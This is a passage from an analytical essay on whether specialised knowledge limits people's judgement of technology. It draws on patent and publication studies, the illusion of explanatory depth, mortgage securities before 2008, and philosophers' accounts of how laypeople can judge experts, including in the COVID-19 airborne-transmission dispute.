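Jones's explanation is that people consider the cost of learning a field when they choose it. If a deep field paid no better than a shallow one, few would enter it. Those who did would face less competition and earn more, and others would follow until incomes were equal. Education takes the same share of income in every field, so inventors would then spend the same amount on it in each, as in the first two rows of the table. People in deeper fields adjust by learning a smaller part of the circle.

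This explanation accounts for why teams and switching differ between fields when age does not. A simpler explanation for the similar ages is that most people finish their education at about the same age whatever they study, and Jones calculated these averages only for people between 23 and 33, which leaves little room for fields to differ.

### Universities, companies and independent inventors

Critics of the burden-of-knowledge explanation point out that badly run academic institutions could produce the same trends. Cautious funders may prefer established researchers and safe, labour-intensive projects. Scientists would then start their independent careers later, work in larger teams and stay in the field where people already know them.

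Academia cannot be the whole cause of the growth in team size, because organisations outside government, mostly companies, own about 80% of the patents in Jones's data, and teams grew under every type of owner. Organisations do seem to have had a lot to do with it. The average team grew by 0.39 inventors per decade on patents owned by American companies, universities and other non-government organisations, but by only about 0.05 on patents that still belonged to their inventors.

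Specialisation, by contrast, grew faster among inventors who still owned their patents, judging by the decline in how often they switched fields. Many of them had no employer or department to keep them in one field. Perhaps growing knowledge narrows what individuals can do, and organisations determine how readily people form teams to compensate.

Jones's best argument against a purely institutional explanation is that people were studying for longer while lone inventors were switching between fields less. If the frontier of knowledge had not moved, longer study should have left people knowing more fields. This argument is persuasive for the period he studied, but harder to extend past the mid-1990s, when American doctorates stopped getting longer.

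### Scientists' careers

*The Death of Renaissance Scientist* (Risha, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted research articles into 292 fields and counted scientists as generalists if no single field accounted for half of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. The study counted only first-author papers, and a scientist needed just three to be classified, so many classifications rest on very few papers.

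Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later used a better measure. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, they estimated how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more, modelling the number of fields as the number of papers raised to an exponent. The exponent was 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computer science, and 0.23 for Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialised physicist. After a hundred papers, someone like Simon would have worked in about 28 fields and someone like Abbiendi in about three. They defined generalists as the quarter of scientists with the highest exponents. Among scientists who began their careers between 1900 and 2020, the share of generalists fell in all ten disciplines, most steeply in the natural sciences.

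Scientists also tended to resemble their doctoral advisers in how specialised they were, and generalists published fewer papers per year. If universities reward people for publishing a lot, they will hire more specialists, who will train more specialists. This could continue even if the stock of knowledge stopped growing. The study does not separate this effect from the burden of knowledge, and both may be real.

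In the earlier study, Risha and colleagues also compared teams of specialists with teams of generalists, using a measure of "disruption" that is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. As the number of fields a team combined rose from three to ten, specialists' chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3%, while generalists' chance stayed about the same. Fields may be easier to combine when some people know more than one of them. But the measure is based on citations, so a highly disruptive paper may still be of no use to a government.

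Not every study finds that scientists have narrowed their research. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, examined 3,420 physicists who had published at least 50 papers each in the American Physical Society's journals. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by the references the papers shared. The number of topics in a career stayed almost unchanged over the decades, and later physicists switched between topics more often than earlier ones.

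This doesn't necessarily contradict Jones. A physicist can change topics in this sense without leaving physics. Physicists also mostly work with colleagues who can supply what they do not know, which is the reason Jones gave for excluding teams.

### Papers, references, people and teams since 2010

Some of this disagreement arises because "specialisation" can refer to a paper, its sources, its author or its team. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured all four for 47,959 articles from 2010 to 2025, in almost equal numbers from six fields ranging from physics to the humanities.

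Breadth here means the average distance between a paper's topics. The distance is 1/3 for two topics in the same subfield, 2/3 for topics in different subfields of the same field, and 1 for topics in different fields. A paper on a single topic scores 0, and scores rise towards 1 as a paper's topics spread across different fields.

Teams grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022, as Jones predicted. Over the same years, the breadth of papers fell by 0.014, a small change given that the average in 2010 to 2014 was 0.41 in medicine and 0.54 in engineering. This fall does not quite match Jones's model, in which people form teams to cover the whole circle, so larger teams of more specialised people should produce work as broad as before.

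The range of knowledge that papers cited rose by 0.027, an increase barely distinguishable from zero. A narrow paper can still depend on distant fields, as when a study of one mosquito species uses a statistical method from economics.

The results for individuals are the hardest to reconcile with the burden of knowledge. Nee and colleagues reconstructed the earlier publications of randomly chosen authors and compared those who published in 2010–2014 with those who published in 2019–2022. After adjustment for career length and output, breadth was 0.019 higher in the later group. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.008 to a rise of 0.046, so any narrowing must have been tiny. A 6% fall from the typical level of about 0.7 would have been detectable, although this breadth scale is not comparable with Jones's measure of switching.

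The sample covers only about ten years and includes only people with at least three earlier publications. It is quite possible that scientists narrowed over the 20th century, as Lin and colleagues found, and have stayed about as narrow since 2010. Nee and colleagues found no systematic break in the breadth of papers after 2022, when generative AI became widely available.

Scientists still have reasons to specialise. Authors received about 8% more citations for each standard deviation of extra depth, meaning previous work in the paper's subfield. The estimate for breadth was about 2%, with a margin of error that included zero. Experience may explain some of this. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026), a study of nearly a million biomedical papers, found that a paper's impact was more closely related to the team's experience than to its specialisation.

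### Inventing and judging

Patents and papers measure people's capacity to invent or discover, whereas the threshold argument is about their capacity to judge what to do with technology. Someone who has patented only cutting enzymes may have read widely about malaria, but none of these statistics would record it. Citations come closest to showing what people read, and their range has held steady. But a team can cite a paper that only one member understands, or that none has read carefully.

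Jones suggests in a footnote that inventors with broader expertise may be better at evaluating the likely impact and feasibility of their ideas. He means choosing ideas that will succeed and be profitable. In his model, every idea raises productivity by the same amount and none does any harm, so society never has to decide whether to use one.

The model also leaves out broad but shallow knowledge, the kind that a judge of technology would most need. An inventor can choose how much of the circle to learn, but must learn that part to the frontier. Nobody can learn the whole circle to a tenth of its depth, even though by Jones's formula this would take no more effort than learning a tenth of the circle completely. The model therefore excludes passive polymaths, who follow many fields without contributing to them. Whether a tenth of the depth would be enough for a health minister depends on how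 much understanding a sound judgement requires.

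## How much understanding a sound judgement requires

The third premise of the threshold argument is that judging a course of action requires understanding across the fields it involves. This can't be literally true, because people make sensible decisions every day about things they don't understand.

### Weber's streetcar

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic example in *Science as Vocation*, a lecture he delivered to students in Munich on 7 November 1917 and published in 1919 (Tribe, 2018, *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*). He asked whether his listeners knew more about the conditions of their own lives than people in societies without modern science, and answered, "Hardly." A streetcar passenger who is not a physicist has no idea what sets the car in motion, and doesn't need to know, because he can count on how the car will behave and plan around it.

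Weber concluded that scientific progress does not spread knowledge of how things work, only the belief that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". That could mean that a streetcar passenger could learn any one thing he chose, such as how the motor works or how the city pays for the streetcar, or that he could learn all of them. The second claim is much bolder, and it is the one the threshold argument denies. A decision about technology requires something in between, because the people making it need to learn everything that bears on that decision but nothing else.

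A passenger only has to use the streetcar, but a city council deciding whether to build the line has to judge it. Estimating fares, accidents and the effect on shops takes different knowledge from the engineer's, but not necessarily less.

Weber's other example is money. He bet that nearly every economist in the hall would explain differently why it buys sometimes more and sometimes less, yet Germans used it as confidently as they rode streetcars. Six years later the mark collapsed, and by November 1923 a dollar cost more than four trillion marks. People had known that money worked but not why, so they could not tell when it was about to stop working.

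Weber thought that people who work across several fields can at best give specialists useful questions they would not have thought of themselves. He credited amateurs with many of the best hypotheses in science, but said they usually lack reliable methods for evaluating an idea. On this view, a generalist on the council might well ask the right question about the streetcar but be unable to answer it.

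### Taylor's abstractions and Chu's metaphors

The programmer Ian Lance Taylor made a similar case in *Singularity, Schmingularity* in July 2006. He admits that abstractions such as the shop are "vast simplifications", but considers them safe in almost all cases.

This is part of a wider argument that no singularity is coming. Taylor thought that the technologies that changed daily life most, such as railways, electric light, washing machines and vaccines, had arrived more than a generation earlier, and that computers had mattered less than television. He wrote that only true artificial intelligence could speed up change, and he saw no sign of it. That forecast now looks wrong. He also believed that complexity limits itself, because people resist what they cannot understand and do not widely adopt new things until they become familiar.

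If Taylor is right, a technology that nobody could follow would not spread far enough to require a collective decision. But he treats familiarity and understanding as nearly the same, and Weber's passenger was familiar with streetcars without knowing how they worked.

In *What Is the Singularity?* (2014), the economist Ted Chu replies to Vernor Vinge, who compared people after the singularity to goldfish trying to understand civilisation. Chu agrees that people will understand less and less about technology, but says this is nothing new, since few know the technical details of a car or a smartphone. He says people cope by using metaphors to relate complex things to what they already know. He asks why more advanced beings couldn't describe their world to us if we can describe nuclear power to hunter-gatherers.

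Metaphors help people grasp what something is for. Someone told that a reactor is a fire that burns for years without wood would correctly infer that it gives heat, but would also wrongly infer that it leaves harmless ash. People cannot tell from a metaphor alone where it fails, and they need to know this to decide where to put the spent fuel.

### Systems too complicated for their makers

Taylor's answer works only if somebody understands what lies behind each interface. Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, doubts this in *Overcomplicated* (2016), arguing that many systems have become too complex for even the people who build and maintain them to understand fully. Engineers usually add to an old system because replacing it would be too expensive, so large programs contain layers of code by people who left long ago. They also connect systems that nobody designed to work together, and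 write so many special rules for rare cases that these make up much of the system. As a result, maintainers discover some of the system's behaviour only when it goes wrong.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis makes the same complaint in a passage that appears in *When Technology Ceases to Amaze*, in The New Atlantis. He says that once everything is connected to the internet, it is "almost impossible to keep track of how systems actually function". Arbesman adopts Hillis's name for this condition, "the Entanglement".

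Arbesman recommends studying technology as naturalists study animals, by collecting odd cases, testing how the system responds and accepting partial understanding. This is good advice for software, which engineers can usually restart after a mistake. But applying this approach to a self-spreading gene would mean learning from releases that nobody can reverse.

The political theorist Langdon Winner worried about concealment itself. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described how automation takes complexity that people could see in staff and procedures and hides it inside electronic equipment. A bank that replaces three floors of clerks with a computer looks simpler to its customers but has just as many rules as before. On Winner's account, people in such a society know less and less about the systems that sustain them.

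Hidden complexity can be easier to inspect than visible complexity. An auditor can search a computer's records in minutes, whereas few outsiders could have worked out what three floors of clerks were doing. But the auditor has to suspect a problem before looking, and hiding the complexity may make suspicion less likely.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing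 the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people asked to explain cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles may name only one or two correct parts. The illusion was much weaker for facts and stories, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is more specific than general overconfidence.

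The effect is real but often modest. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies with 607 people. In the largest, with 242 adults, the average rating fell from 4.22 to 3.82 after people had tried to explain. The paper also tested whether power makes the illusion worse. If it does, the people who decide about technology could be especially prone to it. In the first study, participants who imagined choosing a flatmate showed a bigger fall than those who imagined needing a room. The two later studies found no such effect.

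Trying to explain something may not be the only reason ratings fall. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, raises the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people repeat a test. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had a control group copy out a text without explaining anything. Wilson notes that the copyists' ratings also fell, though by less. Meyers and colleagues also found that people who had tried to explain a zipper claimed to know less about how snow forms. Failing at one explanation seems to lower people's confidence generally, as well as revealing a gap in what they know about zippers.

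People may also have misunderstood the question. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) suspected that participants asked how well they understood a device were thinking about what it does rather than how it works. They therefore told some of their 83 students from the start to rate their knowledge of its physical workings. Among these students, the illusion disappeared for a manual air pump and shrank for a zipper.

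Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood how each one works. Half the students saw whole objects, such as a closed stapler, and rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average. The other half saw the same devices opened up or taken apart, and their average was 4.22. Ratings were higher for the whole object for 40 of the 41 devices.

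People felt more confident when they could not see the parts, which supports Winner's worry about concealment. Rozenblit and Keil had compared different devices and found the reverse, that people were most overconfident about those with more of their parts visible. But Zemla and Corral point out that devices with visible parts tend to have fewer parts. Comparing two pictures of the same device avoids this problem.

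All these experiments measure how well people think they can explain a device. Somebody who is wrong about how a zipper works can still choose a good coat, so the illusion counts against people's judgement only if it affects what they decide. A 2013 study seemed to show that it does. According to The New Atlantis, participants who tried to explain how a policy such as a national flat tax would work became more moderate about it, while those who only listed their reasons did not. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) tried three times to reproduce the moderation and failed. Even if the effect were reliable, the participants' more moderate opinions would not necessarily be better.

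The experiments count more heavily against Taylor's claim that complexity is limited because people resist what they cannot understand. To resist something for that reason, people have to notice that they don't understand it, and a familiar object in a smooth case makes them feel that they do. Other people's knowledge can have the same effect. Wilson describes an experiment in which participants rated their own understanding of invented phenomena higher when they heard that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make outside information easier to reach. Taylor says that in almost all cases people know what they need to know, but people are poor judges of whether they do.

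### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the year American house prices peaked, Taylor suggested that financial markets might be an exception. With the mortgage securities that failed soon afterwards, specialists understood the parts fairly well but not how the parts interacted.

Banks combined thousands of home loans into a pool and sold bonds that paid out as the borrowers repaid. They divided the bonds into slices. If some borrowers defaulted, the bottom slice lost money first, then the middle slices, and the top slice only if losses were very large. The middle slices were hard to sell, so bankers combined those from many pools and divided them into new slices, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Rating agencies gave the top slices of CDOs their highest grade, AAA, the same as the safest government bonds.

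For a pension fund, the rating was an abstraction in Taylor's sense because it replaced thousands of loans with three letters. It was also a metaphor in Chu's sense because it mapped an unfamiliar security onto a familiar one.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows what could go wrong. Suppose a CDO holds 100 middle-slice bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the bonds fail independently, like separate throws of a die, five will fail on average, and the chance of more than 20 failing is about one in 50 million.

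Now suppose that the bonds depend on the national housing market. There is a 95% chance that prices hold up, in which case each bond has a 2% chance of failing, and a 5% chance that they fall everywhere, in which case each has a 62% chance:

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.62 = 0.05$$

Each bond still has a 5% chance of failing, so an analyst who examined it alone would give it the same rating as before. But if prices fall, about 62 of the 100 bonds fail together. The top slice now has about a one in 20 chance of losing money. Every individual rating is correct in both cases, yet the top slice is more than two million times as risky in the second case.

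The rating agencies assumed that these bonds would move together to some degree, but they badly underestimated how closely. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), traces part of the failure to a division of labour. One group of analysts evaluated mortgage bonds, and another evaluated CDOs with different methods, using the first group's ratings as an input. American house prices then fell by more than a quarter. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

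Specialisation was not the only cause. Some lenders sold on loans made to borrowers whose stated incomes were false, so the parts were less well understood than they seemed. The banks paid the agencies to rate their products, which gave the agencies little reason to look for problems.

The interaction was also simple enough for a person to understand, since a basic version can be explained in two paragraphs with some school arithmetic. A few investors worked it out in time and made fortunes by betting against the securities. The case is strong evidence that a group can overlook something that falls between its specialties, but poor evidence for a threshold of incomprehensibility, because one person could have understood what the experts missed without mastering either specialty.

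### When an abstraction can be trusted

Streetcars and AAA ratings both let people rely on something without knowing how it worked, so it would be useful to know in advance which kind of abstraction one is dealing with. An abstraction amounts to a rule that if you do one thing, another will follow. People who don't know the mechanism have only its record to go on, and this record is a good guide under four conditions:

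- **Stable behaviour.** The thing must go on working as it did when people built up the record.
- **Tested range.** The record must include conditions like the present ones. A bridge that has carried cars for decades may not carry tanks.
- **Visible failure.** People must notice failures and be able to trace them to their cause. Otherwise a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the damage.
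- **Reversibility.** No record rules out failure altogether, so people must be able to stop and undo most of the harm.

The length of the record matters too. Suppose something has worked *n* times in a row and has the same chance *p* of failing each time, independently of the others. The highest value of *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

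After 3,000 journeys without an accident, a passenger can be fairly confident that the risk is below one in 1,000 per journey. In 2006 the United States had gone roughly 60 years without a large national fall in house prices, but by the same calculation, that record is compatible with a risk of one in 20 every year.

| | Stable behaviour | Tested range | Visible failure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
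| Streetcar | Yes, with maintenance | Thousands of ordinary journeys | It stops or crashes | The city can close the line |
| AAA slice of a CDO | Only while house prices held up | No large national fall in prices | Losses appeared long after the sale | Few buyers once trouble began |
| Gene-drive mosquito | Mosquitoes may evolve resistance | Caged populations | Ecological harm is hard to detect and trace | No proven way to recall it |

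A technology can meet all four conditions for its users and still fail them for everyone else. From the 1930s, refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons, which did not catch fire or poison anyone, so their owners had good reason to be satisfied. But the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Chemists did not identify the danger until 1974, and scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. A user's record with the refrigerator would not have helped a government decide whether to permit the chemicals.

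New technologies meet these conditions poorly because their records are short. Powerful ones do so because each use affects a lot at once, which leaves fewer separate trials to learn from and more to undo. A transport company can try a new streetcar on one line, but ozone-depleting chemicals can damage the ozone layer around the world wherever they are released.

Both problems can be eased, because people can partly create the conditions they need. Regulators of new medicines, which are often powerful and unlike earlier drugs, require trials on small groups before large ones, collect reports of side effects and can withdraw a drug from sale. Confined field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes would likewise test them outside cages, but a trial that reliably confines the mosquitoes cannot show everything that will happen when they spread.

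The third premise is therefore false where all four conditions hold, because a good record can replace most knowledge of the mechanism. Where any of them fails, a judge needs to know what the abstraction leaves out, which may still be much less than a specialist knows. An investor in CDOs needed to ask what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once. A health minister considering gene drives needs to know how uncertain the estimate of mosquito suppression is and which risks rise and fall with it, but not how the cell repairs its DNA.

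However, she cannot learn from the abstraction whether the conditions hold. She would need an ecologist to judge whether results from caged mosquitoes apply to the wetlands in her country, and unless she becomes one herself, she will have to decide whether to believe the ecologist's answer.

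## Whether people can judge experts whose field they do not share

A minister deciding whether to believe an ecologist is in much the same position as everybody else. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed some beliefs he held without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He used "epistemic dependence" to mean believing something on the word of others whose evidence one cannot assess. If nobody can understand every field, judging technology largely means choosing whom to believe.

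### Hardwig's case for deference

Suppose a cardiologist has good evidence that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient doesn't have this evidence and might not understand it, but has good reason to think that the cardiologist did the right tests and knows how to read them. On Hardwig's account, the patient's belief that the heartbeat is harmless is then rational. This is an odd kind of rationality, because the patient's evidence is only about the cardiologist. It also requires that someone in the chain of people relying on each other's word has examined the heart.

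If people could rationally believe only what they had checked themselves, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which Hardwig thought absurd. The argument for a threshold comes close to that conclusion, since it implies that new knowledge weakens the judgement of anyone who cannot absorb it.

Hardwig advised that a lay person who recognises an expert should usually not make up her own mind. She may raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. She can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but then she depends on even more experts. She may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is biased or lying. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig granted that she has no method for deciding between them, and must either suspend belief or choose on some basis that isn't rational.

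Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on charmed particles, which exist for only a tiny fraction of a second. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm.

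Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimenters could have built the equipment. Yet Bugg was confident in the result. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the team rather than to any one member.

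This example shows that people who depend on one another can produce knowledge, but it is a favourable case. The authors shared a discipline, and they met to argue about the analysis before they published it. A minister reading conflicting reports from two ecologists does not share their discipline, and Hardwig gives her no basis for deciding which to believe.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

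The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought that trust in experts need not be as blind as Hardwig had described. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) points out that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are better than a rival expert's. He discusses five kinds of evidence that the novice could use.

A novice can judge experts partly by how they argue. She can rarely tell whether their premises are true, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, because debaters practise them and lawyers coach witnesses to give them.

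She can also count how many other experts agree with each side, and find out how other experts rate the two rivals, including through their degrees and professional qualifications. Goldman's warning about counting is the most original part of his paper. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the fact that one expert believes it and *Y* the fact that a second expert does. To update her opinion, the novice multiplies her odds on *H* by

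$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an expert would accept *H* 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. The left-hand fraction is then 2, and a novice who thought *H* 50% likely should think it about 67% likely after learning that the expert accepts it. If a second expert who also accepts *H* is equally good and judges independently, the right-hand fraction is also 2, and the probability rises to 80%. A third such expert would raise it to 89%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the right-hand fraction is 1, and the probability stays at 67% however many such followers there are. The same is true of someone who follows the first expert only some of the time, if he is equally likely to do so whether that expert is right or wrong.

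The number of experts who agree is therefore informative only if the novice knows something about how they reached their opinions. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It seems too strong when many followers have each chosen the same leader carefully, because their agreement is some evidence that the leader is good. But the novice would then need to know how carefully they chose.

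Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have mostly paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising, which could explain part of the gap without bias. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, because everyone they might ask has it too.

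Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody in the street there will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. She can then give some credit to people successful astronomers train or recommend.

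The experts whom governments most need to judge often have no track record to check. An ecologist's forecast of how a gene-drive release will affect a wetland may not be testable for decades, and may be hard to check even then. Goldman calls his conclusion about whether laypeople can judge experts "decidedly mixed".

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens who can't assess scientific reasoning can still work out which scientists to trust by considering four things.

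- Expertise. She ranks people on eight levels, from lay people up to leaders of the field. A scientist with a doctorate in another subject ranks below a statistician assessing the field's statistics, who ranks below someone with a doctorate in the field itself.
- Honesty. Bad signs include money from someone with a stake in the answer, fabricated data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents.
- Responsibility. Good scientists submit their work to peer review, share their data and respond to criticism.
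- Consensus. Lay people should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts largely agree, and then accept what they agree on, even if a few scientists dissent.

Anderson gives an example of how an outsider might notice that someone isn't responding to criticism. A person who denies evolution says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier just repeats the claim. Somebody who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

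She tests her criteria on global warming and finds that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply them. In support, she cites a survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman (2009), in which 75 of the 77 climate specialists who were actively publishing on the subject said that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures.

Many Americans nevertheless rejected this conclusion. Anderson acknowledges this and blames it partly on misleading media reports and on people spending time mainly with others who share their opinions. But the task may be harder than she suggests. To establish that there is a consensus, a citizen has to find reviews of the research and judge whether a survey questioned a representative sample of the right experts. Most people who can do this learned how at university.

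Climate change is also a favourable test, because scientists had studied the question for decades. Governments often have to act before a consensus exists.

### How the coronavirus spread

The dispute in 2020 over how people caught COVID-19 is a harder test for both philosophers. In March the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that the disease was not airborne. It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground, so people should keep their distance and wash their hands. In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton, backed by more than 200 other scientists, published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission*. They argued that tiny particles could hang in the air and infect people across a room, which would make ventilation important. A head teacher who could afford to scrub desks or improve the ventilation, but not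 both, had to decide whom to believe.

Goldman's criteria would not have helped her much. Both sides had answers to objections. Defenders of the official view pointed out that each patient infected only two or three others on average, far fewer than with measles, which is airborne. Their opponents could reply that tuberculosis is also airborne and spreads slowly. Most national health agencies sided with the WHO, but many of them relied on its guidance, and the scientists on the other side had all signed the same text, so she could not have worked out how many independent opinions there were on either side.

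Evidence about motives was no clearer. Airborne spread would have meant that many more health workers needed respirators, which were scarce, so health authorities had a reason to hope it was rare. Scientists who studied airborne particles stood to gain if their subject became important. As for past success, the WHO had a long record with epidemics and its critics had one with air pollution, but neither had a record with this virus. A choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020 came close to being a public test. About 53 of the 61 people there caught or probably caught the disease, but the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks, so airborne spread was not the only possible explanation.

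Anderson's ranking has a different problem. The head teacher would have had to know which field the question belonged to. The physicists were outsiders if it was about infectious disease, and most of the doctors were outsiders if it was about how particles move through air. Similarly, Lumsden and Ulatowski write in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment* that they would not know whether to ask a geophysicist, a structural engineer or a geologist if Auckland's Sky Tower could survive a large earthquake.

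Anderson would have told the head teacher to suspend judgement, since there was no consensus. This was sensible advice about what to believe, but the school still had to open or stay shut. She could decide about the windows without settling the dispute, because opening them would help a great deal if the critics were right and do little harm if they were wrong. People can sometimes judge a course of action without judging the experts, although this is much harder when precautions depend on scarce supplies, as they did for hospitals that could not get enough respirators.

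The critics turned out to be right about the importance of airborne spread. Dyani Lewis reported in Nature in 2022 that the WHO took until December 2021 to use the word "airborne" on its public page about how the disease spreads. Someone who treated the question as purely medical and applied Anderson's ranking would have backed the wrong side for most of that time.

### Millgram's "Great Endarkenment"

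The experts in this dispute had trouble convincing one another as well as the public. The philosopher Elijah Millgram offers a general explanation in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the most developed case for pessimism about specialists. The title refers to the Enlightenment, whose thinkers urged people to reason for themselves instead of deferring to religious authority. Millgram argues that their success produced so much specialised knowledge that people again have to defer, now to specialists.

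Millgram describes human beings as "serial hyperspecialisers". Unlike bees and ants, whose roles are fixed, people can learn a very narrow occupation, leave it and learn another. One real person he describes began as a dancer, worked for architects who designed theatres, moved to a computing department and became vice-president of a bank. Each move requires learning a new vocabulary and new standards for what counts as a good reason and what to ignore. Millgram admits that he once stood on his own roof and could not understand what the roofer was telling him.

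Even people who write for a living can disagree about what makes a good argument. Millgram (2018) reports in *Are you Serious?* that an argument philosophers find elegant and compelling can seem roundabout and fragile to historians, while a case historians find decisive can look to philosophers like clumsily piled-up evidence.

Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, summarises the argument that Millgram builds on this. Its premises are roughly as follows.

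1. People now specialise so narrowly that each field has its own vocabulary, knowledge and way of reasoning.
2. Someone trained in one field therefore cannot assess the reasoning of another.
3. Arguments about what to do with modern science draw on many fields.
4. So nobody is in a position to assess such an argument as a whole.
5. Mistakes build up in arguments that nobody can assess.
6. So decisions that need several fields will tend to be bad ones.

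Millgram's argument is stronger than the argument for a threshold in one respect. If the only obstacle were the amount to learn, a minister could overcome it by reading good summaries. But on Millgram's account, she would assess them by the standards of her own training, so she might misjudge which parts were well supported.

Specialists also leave things out when they give advice. According to Lumsden and Ulatowski, Millgram thinks the function of the word "ought" in a specialised society is to let people tell outsiders that there are good reasons for doing something without giving the reasons. If someone says you ought to use the nearest cash machine, you can see that the advice no longer applies when a suspicious character is standing beside it. Few ministers could tell when an epidemiologist's advice no longer applied. An AAA rating had the same weakness before 2008, because investors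 received the recommendation without the assumption about house prices it relied on.

The dispute about the coronavirus gives Millgram some support. Specialists in infection control relied heavily on patterns of illness among patients, while aerosol scientists gave more weight to measurements and the physics of moving air. Each side could think the other was ignoring the evidence that mattered.

But the second premise exaggerates how isolated fields are. Lumsden and Ulatowski, developing a point of Nguyen's, describe a chain from quantum physics to ordinary life. A specialist in semiconductors understands enough of the physicist's work to use it, a hardware engineer understands the semiconductors, and everybody else can tell whether the computer works. Nobody in the chain needs to assess all of it. Lumsden and Ulatowski reply on Millgram's behalf that partial isolation can still cause trouble.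 That is fair, but the fourth premise is less certain if isolation is only partial.

The fifth premise fails when something outside the argument exposes the mistakes, as testing does for airliners. Millgram's argument is therefore most worrying for decisions whose results are slow to appear or hard to trace, such as changes to an ecosystem.

### Cognitive islands

Outsiders are most at risk in what Nguyen calls cognitive islands, fields in which it takes an expert to recognise an expert. An island has no test that outsiders can apply and no connection to a field that has one. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Quantum physics isn't one either, because it is connected to computers that people can test. Nguyen suggests that ethics and the appreciation of art may be islands.

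Bad judgement can reinforce itself. Someone with poor moral judgement is likely to choose a poor moral adviser, who will make that person's judgement worse and may recommend further advisers of the same kind. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He considers the risk serious, but he thinks people on an island have some ways of finding good advisers, so he does not conclude that expert advice there is useless.

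If Nguyen is right about ethics, his idea matters more for technology than the examples of art and morality suggest. The gene-drive decision includes weighing a child's life against harm to a wetland, and deciding how much risk people may impose on neighbours who have not agreed to it. A government can test an entomologist's count of mosquitoes, but it has no comparable test for an ethicist's advice on these questions. But the moral part of the decision is not especially new or technical. People in 1500 had no independent test of moral expertise either, so cognitive islands of this kind can't explain why judgement would have become harder since.

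### Asking experts to explain themselves

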